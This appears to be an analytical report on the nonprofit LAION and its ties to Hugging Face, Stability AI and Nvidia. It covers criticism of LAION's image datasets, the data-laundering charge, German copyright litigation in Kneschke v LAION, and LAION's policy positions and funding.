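Hugging Face hosted LAION's data while some of its own researchers criticised datasets of that kind. Yacine Jernite, who led its Machine Learning and Society team, told Bloomberg that a model is "a very direct reflection of what it's trained on". Jernite added that guardrails on a finished product don't solve the problem, because users will find ways around them. These comments appeared in Bloomberg's profile of LAION, but Jernite's quoted words are about generative models in general.

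Schuhmann told Bloomberg that LAION could have filtered out violent content but kept it because it would speed up the development of software that detects violence. The LAION-5B paper gives a similar reason for tagging offensive images instead of deleting them. Jernite's point about guardrails does not fully rebut this defense, since a developer can drop the tagged rows before training. But that only works if the tags catch most of the harmful material.

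Sasha Luccioni, another Hugging Face researcher, helped to test whether they do. *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), which she wrote with Abeba Birhane and others, compared captions from LAION-400M and the larger LAION-2B. The team measured the proportion of captions flagged by software that detects hateful, targeted and aggressive language. Hateful content was nearly 12% higher in LAION-2B. Filtering by LAION's scores for sexual content did not remove all the hateful content, because LAION had computed those scores from the images alone, and a harmless image can have a hateful caption.

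The second finding is more damaging for LAION because it shows a gap in the tags that its defence relies on. The first is harder to interpret because LAION had also loosened its CLIP filter between the two datasets, so size may not be the only cause of the increase.

LAION had responded to such criticism before. In 2021, Birhane and two colleagues found pornography and malignant stereotypes in LAION-400M, and Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that findings like these led them to improve the tagging in LAION-5B. They still favored publishing the data, and Hugging Face kept hosting it.

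### Nvidia's planned purchase

On 3 September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that Hugging Face would remain an open platform and that users would not need Nvidia's hardware to build on it.

The deal has not closed. In late October, the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). Huang left his post at Nvidia for less than three weeks in November. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that Nvidia's leadership changes had not derailed the plan (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*,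 2026). On 4 December, the companies still expected to close the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it.

Nothing has changed for LAION yet. If the sale goes through, Nvidia, which makes the GPUs LAION used to train its best-known CLIP models, will also own the main outlet for LAION's data. Huang's promises are mostly about models, cloud providers and chips. These matter less to LAION because it publishes tables of links, which are the same on any hardware. Storage prices and the rules on which datasets may stay on Hugging Face matter more, and Huang did not mention either.

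Nvidia has good reason to keep plenty of models and datasets on the platform. It has published more than 250 datasets there itself, and Huang calls the company the largest contributor of open models and data. The more likely danger for LAION is that Nvidia will be cautious about lawsuits. By April 2023, two lawsuits over image generators had named LAION's data, though neither was against LAION. Nvidia's wealth makes it a more attractive target for such lawsuits than Hugging Face, and it might remove a disputed dataset rather than defend it in court.

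LAION could move the table quite easily, since 800 gigabytes is small by the standards of the field and LAION has used storage at Jülich before. But LAION's announcement of Re-LAION-5B lists only Hugging Face as a host, and The Eye's old copy was of the version that LAION withdrew. A new host would also need its own access controls, and researchers would have to change every script that fetches the data by its Hugging Face name. The audience would be hardest to replace, since more than 18 million people use Hugging Face and many of them look there first.

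## Did these ties cost LAION its independence?

Andy Baio, an American programmer and blogger, made the best-known version of the charge in *AI Data Laundering*, an essay he published in September 2022, a month after the release of Stable Diffusion. His first example was Make-A-Video, a video generator Meta had trained partly on clips that academics had gathered for research from YouTube and the stock agency Shutterstock. Baio saw the same arrangement behind Stable Diffusion. A university group in Munich had developed the model, LAION had supplied the data, and Stability AI had funded both. He argued that companies avoid accountability, and perhaps legal liability, by leaving data collection to non-commercial groups, because a copyright claim is harder to win against researchers. The researchers then publish under an open licence, and the company uses the results commercially.

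The charge is more serious under German law than Baio suggested. The law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns and correlations. Section 44b of the Copyright Act covers everyone, including companies, but lets rights holders opt out. Section 60d covers research organisations and allows no opt-out. So a company that wanted to analyse photographs whose owners had opted out would benefit from having a friendly non-profit copy them.

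The charge is weaker when applied to the data LAION handed over. Anyone who trains a model on LAION-5B has to download the images again, and that second copying needs its own legal basis. LAION's research status doesn't pass to Stability with the dataset. Stability did get the benefit of LAION's extensive sorting, and some distance from the people whose pictures it used. LAION could answer a photographer's complaint by saying that it stored no pictures, and Stability could answer that someone else had compiled the list.

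### What the lawsuits allege

In January 2023 three artists brought a class action in California against Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt. Their complaint describes LAION as an organisation that Stability paid to scrape images. The next month Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability in Delaware. Getty alleged "upon information and belief" that Stability had given LAION money and significant computing resources to produce its datasets, as part of a scheme to infringe copyright. American lawyers use that phrase for things they have reason to suspect but can't yet prove.

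Neither allegation has been proven in court. In August 2024 the judge in the artists' case let their main copyright claims proceed, but at that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true. Getty also sued in London, but during the 2025 trial it dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

DeepLearning.AI's *German Court Says LAION Didn't Violate Copyrights* reports that several other artists have sued LAION itself. This may be a mistaken reference to the class action, whose defendants are all companies.

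The dates don't support either complaint. Stability's first GPUs came too late for the company to have commissioned LAION-5B, though it did help finish the dataset.

### Schuhmann's reply

Schuhmann told MLcon that LAION is "not a satellite organisation of Stability AI". Mostaque had set no conditions, and Schuhmann's unpaid work and refused job offers are good evidence of his motives. But independence also depends on whether anyone else could force LAION to act or stop it from acting.

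LAION's legal form protects its independence quite well. It is a registered association, the usual form for a German club. Unless the articles provide otherwise, the members of such an association elect the board and have one vote each. The tax rules for charities forbid paying profits to members, and there are no shares to buy, so Stability could have controlled LAION only through its members or by threatening to withdraw support. Only one of LAION's eight founders and founding members is known to have worked for Stability, and Stability is not known to have had a say in choosing the board.

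How much money Stability gave LAION is less clear. heise online's *Stock photographer sues AI association LAION* reports that both LAION and Stability described Stability's donation as small and made only once. A single small donation fits the "continuous financial support" acknowledged in the LAION-5B paper only if that phrase also covered free computing time, which was worth far more.

LAION was most exposed through its reliance on that computing time. Mostaque could have influenced its choice of projects without a board seat by threatening to cut off the GPUs, though there is no known report that he did. Losing the cluster would have hurt LAION but would not have closed it down.

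Stability plainly gained from LAION's work, but so did Google, which is not known to have given LAION anything. A company that paid for laundering would expect something its rivals didn't get, and Stability got the same LAION-5B as everyone else. The laundering charge is strongest for LAION-Aesthetics, if it holds at all, because Stability and its academic partners had it before the public did.

LAION's warning that the dataset was for research only, not for finished products, is weak evidence of its independence. The warning may have been sincere, but an organisation laundering data would also want to put a research purpose on record. It also had no legal force, since LAION released the dataset's table under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use with credit.

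### Kneschke v LAION

Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, found his pictures in LAION-5B and sued LAION in Hamburg in 2023 over one photograph. In the second half of 2021, LAION had downloaded a watermarked preview of it from a stock agency's website to check whether the image matched its description. The agency's terms of use prohibited access by bots. Kneschke asked the court to forbid LAION from copying the photograph again for a training dataset.

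The case bears on LAION's independence because a research organisation can't use the section 60d exception if it works with a private company that has both decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. The EU directive behind the German rule gives the example of a company that influences an organisation as its shareholder or member. Lawmakers evidently had structural control in mind, and gifts of money or computing time probably wouldn't count as decisive influence.

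Kneschke had already argued on his blog, relying heavily on dates, that LAION was entangled with Stability. As heise online reported, LAION entered the register of associations in February 2022, after most of the work on LAION-5B. Kneschke concluded that it could not claim a research organisation's rights for 2021, and he doubted that it had existed before it registered. The timing does look suspicious, because Stability's first GPUs had arrived only weeks before the registration. But a German association can exist before it registers, and the Regional Court treated LAION as already existing when it made the dataset.

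In court, Kneschke argued that a company had directly influenced LAION by financing the dataset and filling important positions at LAION with its own employees. He pointed to a LAION co-founder who was the company's head of machine learning operations and to another LAION member who was a research scientist at the company. The published judgment leaves out the names, but the company is almost certainly Stability, and the descriptions fit Richard Vencu and Katherine Crowson.

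The Regional Court dismissed the case on 27 September 2024. It held that making a dataset can count as scientific research even if the dataset yields no new knowledge by itself, because researchers need it for later work. The court also found that LAION's purpose was non-commercial because it gave the dataset away. The judges considered an organisation's funding irrelevant to that question, so even proof of large payments from Stability would not have changed this finding.

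Funding could still matter to whether the company had decisive influence over LAION, but the judges found that Kneschke had not offered enough to show it. The fact that two members worked for the company did not prove that it directed the association. Kneschke also had not claimed that the company received LAION-5B before anyone else, only that it used the dataset for its own service.

Kneschke did make such a claim about another company. He produced a 2021 chat in which, by his reading, a LAION co-founder agreed to give that company early access to a smaller dataset for $5,000. LAION did not dispute that the chat was genuine. The sum matches the gift from the start-up owner who later became Midjourney's chief engineer, so the company was probably his. The judges left open whether the chat meant what Kneschke said, and whether an offer of early access would be enough. Kneschke had not said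 whether LAION ever gave the access, and had not shown that the company had decisive influence.

The chat is still awkward for LAION. If Kneschke read it correctly, a founder was willing to offer early access in exchange for money before Mostaque got involved. That suggests some of LAION's early support came with conditions, though it doesn't mean LAION was under anyone's control.

### What the burden of proof leaves open

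Under section 60d, the person who objects to the copying has to prove the company's influence. The Regional Court therefore decided that Kneschke had not shown that Stability controlled LAION, without deciding whether LAION was independent.

Kneschke would have had difficulty proving influence. German civil courts don't make the two sides exchange internal documents on the scale American courts do. According to members of EleutherAI, LAION also did a good part of its work on a private chat server. An outsider had to rely on job titles, public acknowledgments and leaked chats.

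But he also seems to have missed the best public evidence for half of his argument, Stability's early access to LAION-Aesthetics. So no court is known to have examined this access, which was the closest exchange between the two organisations. The evidence probably wouldn't have won him the case, because LAION downloaded his photograph in 2021, before LAION-Aesthetics existed, and he would still have had to prove decisive influence.

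Kneschke appealed and lost again on 10 December 2025. *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the press release from the appeal court (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht), gives two separate grounds. The first is section 44b, the exception open to everyone. The Regional Court had doubted that LAION could use it, because the stock agency had reserved its rights in its terms of use. Such a reservation counts only if it is machine-readable, and the Regional Court was inclined to accept ordinary written language, since software can now understand it. The appeal judges held that the agency's reservation was not machine-readable. According to *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of a court press release by the picture-industry association CEPIC, Kneschke had not shown that machines could read such a text in the second half of 2021.

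The second ground is section 60d, on which the appeal judges were blunter than the Regional Court. They said no private company had a decisive influence on LAION. They also thought it natural that companies could use the dataset, since LAION's open-source approach makes its results available to everybody.

If section 44b covered the copying, as the first ground holds, LAION would have won even as a wholly owned subsidiary of Stability, because companies can use that exception too. A company copying the same preview in Germany in 2021 would then not have needed to launder the copying through a non-profit.

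The appeal ruling also weakens the argument, made in Open Future's *LAION vs Kneschke* after the first judgment, that Kneschke sued the wrong party and would have done better against Stability, which could not claim the research exception. That argument relies on the Regional Court's view that the agency's reservation was machine-readable, which the appeal judges rejected. Open Future is a European think tank that campaigned alongside LAION on the EU's AI Act, so it is also not a neutral observer.

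The appeal court allowed a further appeal, and the Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. An AFP report, Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, describes the hearing. Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not done data mining, because mining means analysing large amounts of data and LAION had compared one image with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of mining, because it yields information about whether the image and text match. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, which left open whether an exception justified it. He also said that the judges would have to refer any open questions about the underlying EU law to the European Court of Justice, which could delay a final ruling for a long time.

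The Federal Court will announce its decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The decision may not address Stability, because if the judges agree that section 44b covered the download, they can reject the appeal without considering who influenced LAION.

### Where LAION stood on policy

LAION's public disagreement with Mostaque over the pace of AI research suggests that it kept some independence from Stability AI. In March 2023 Mostaque signed an open letter that called on all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Within days, LAION launched a petition asking governments to keep up the pace of open research and to build an international, publicly funded facility with about 100,000 AI accelerators, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

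This is modest evidence of independence, since LAION was publicly asking for an alternative to its own donor's cluster. But Mostaque soon said that he didn't agree with everything in the letter, so his position was closer to LAION's than the documents suggest. Stability also had little to fear from the petition, because it built products on open models and could have used whatever the proposed facility released.

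In July 2023 LAION joined its other two partners, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, along with GitHub, Creative Commons and Open Future, in a joint paper on the AI Act, which the EU was then negotiating. They asked lawmakers to make clear that people who merely share open-source AI components online don't take on the duties of companies that sell AI products, and to set lighter requirements for open models. Hugging Face had an obvious commercial interest in this, because its business is hosting such components.

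LAION had its own reasons to support the joint paper, apart from its ties to Hugging Face. It publishes models and datasets, so strict rules would have affected it directly, and it had already sent the European Parliament its own open letter defending open-source AI that April. Stability did not sign the joint paper.

### Funding and reputation in 2026

No single sponsor stands out today. LAION asks the public for money, computing power and storage, keeps its main datasets on Hugging Face, and works with Intel. The Jülich Supercomputing Centre employs two of its founders, so German taxpayers indirectly pay for some of its research. The size of each contribution is unknown. LAION is not known to have published itemised accounts, and German law doesn't generally require an association to do so. Outsiders therefore can't rule out a large private donor, but LAION would have less reason to ask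 for storage on its homepage if it had one.

LAION's reputation rose with Stability's. Stable Diffusion made LAION known far beyond machine learning in the summer of 2022, and that autumn the LAION-5B paper won an award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Stable Diffusion's success also made artists angry at LAION. LAION had published LAION-400M a year earlier with far less public protest, because illustrators didn't see what such data could do until a popular product used it.

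LAION caused some of its own trouble. Kneschke asked it to remove his photographs. By his account, its lawyers replied that it had none to delete and billed him nearly €900 for making an unjustified claim. This was a poor way to treat a freelance photographer, especially for a volunteer group that presented itself as the public's alternative to big tech companies.

The worst damage came in December 2023, with the discovery of links to suspected child abuse images in LAION's own data. The damage spread to Stability, which had trained on that data. Mostaque's resignation three months later doesn't seem to have hurt LAION in the same way. By then the two had less to do with each other, and newspapers covered his departure as a story about Stability's finances. Since then, two Hamburg court rulings that LAION's work counts as research have probably helped its reputation more than any partner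 has.
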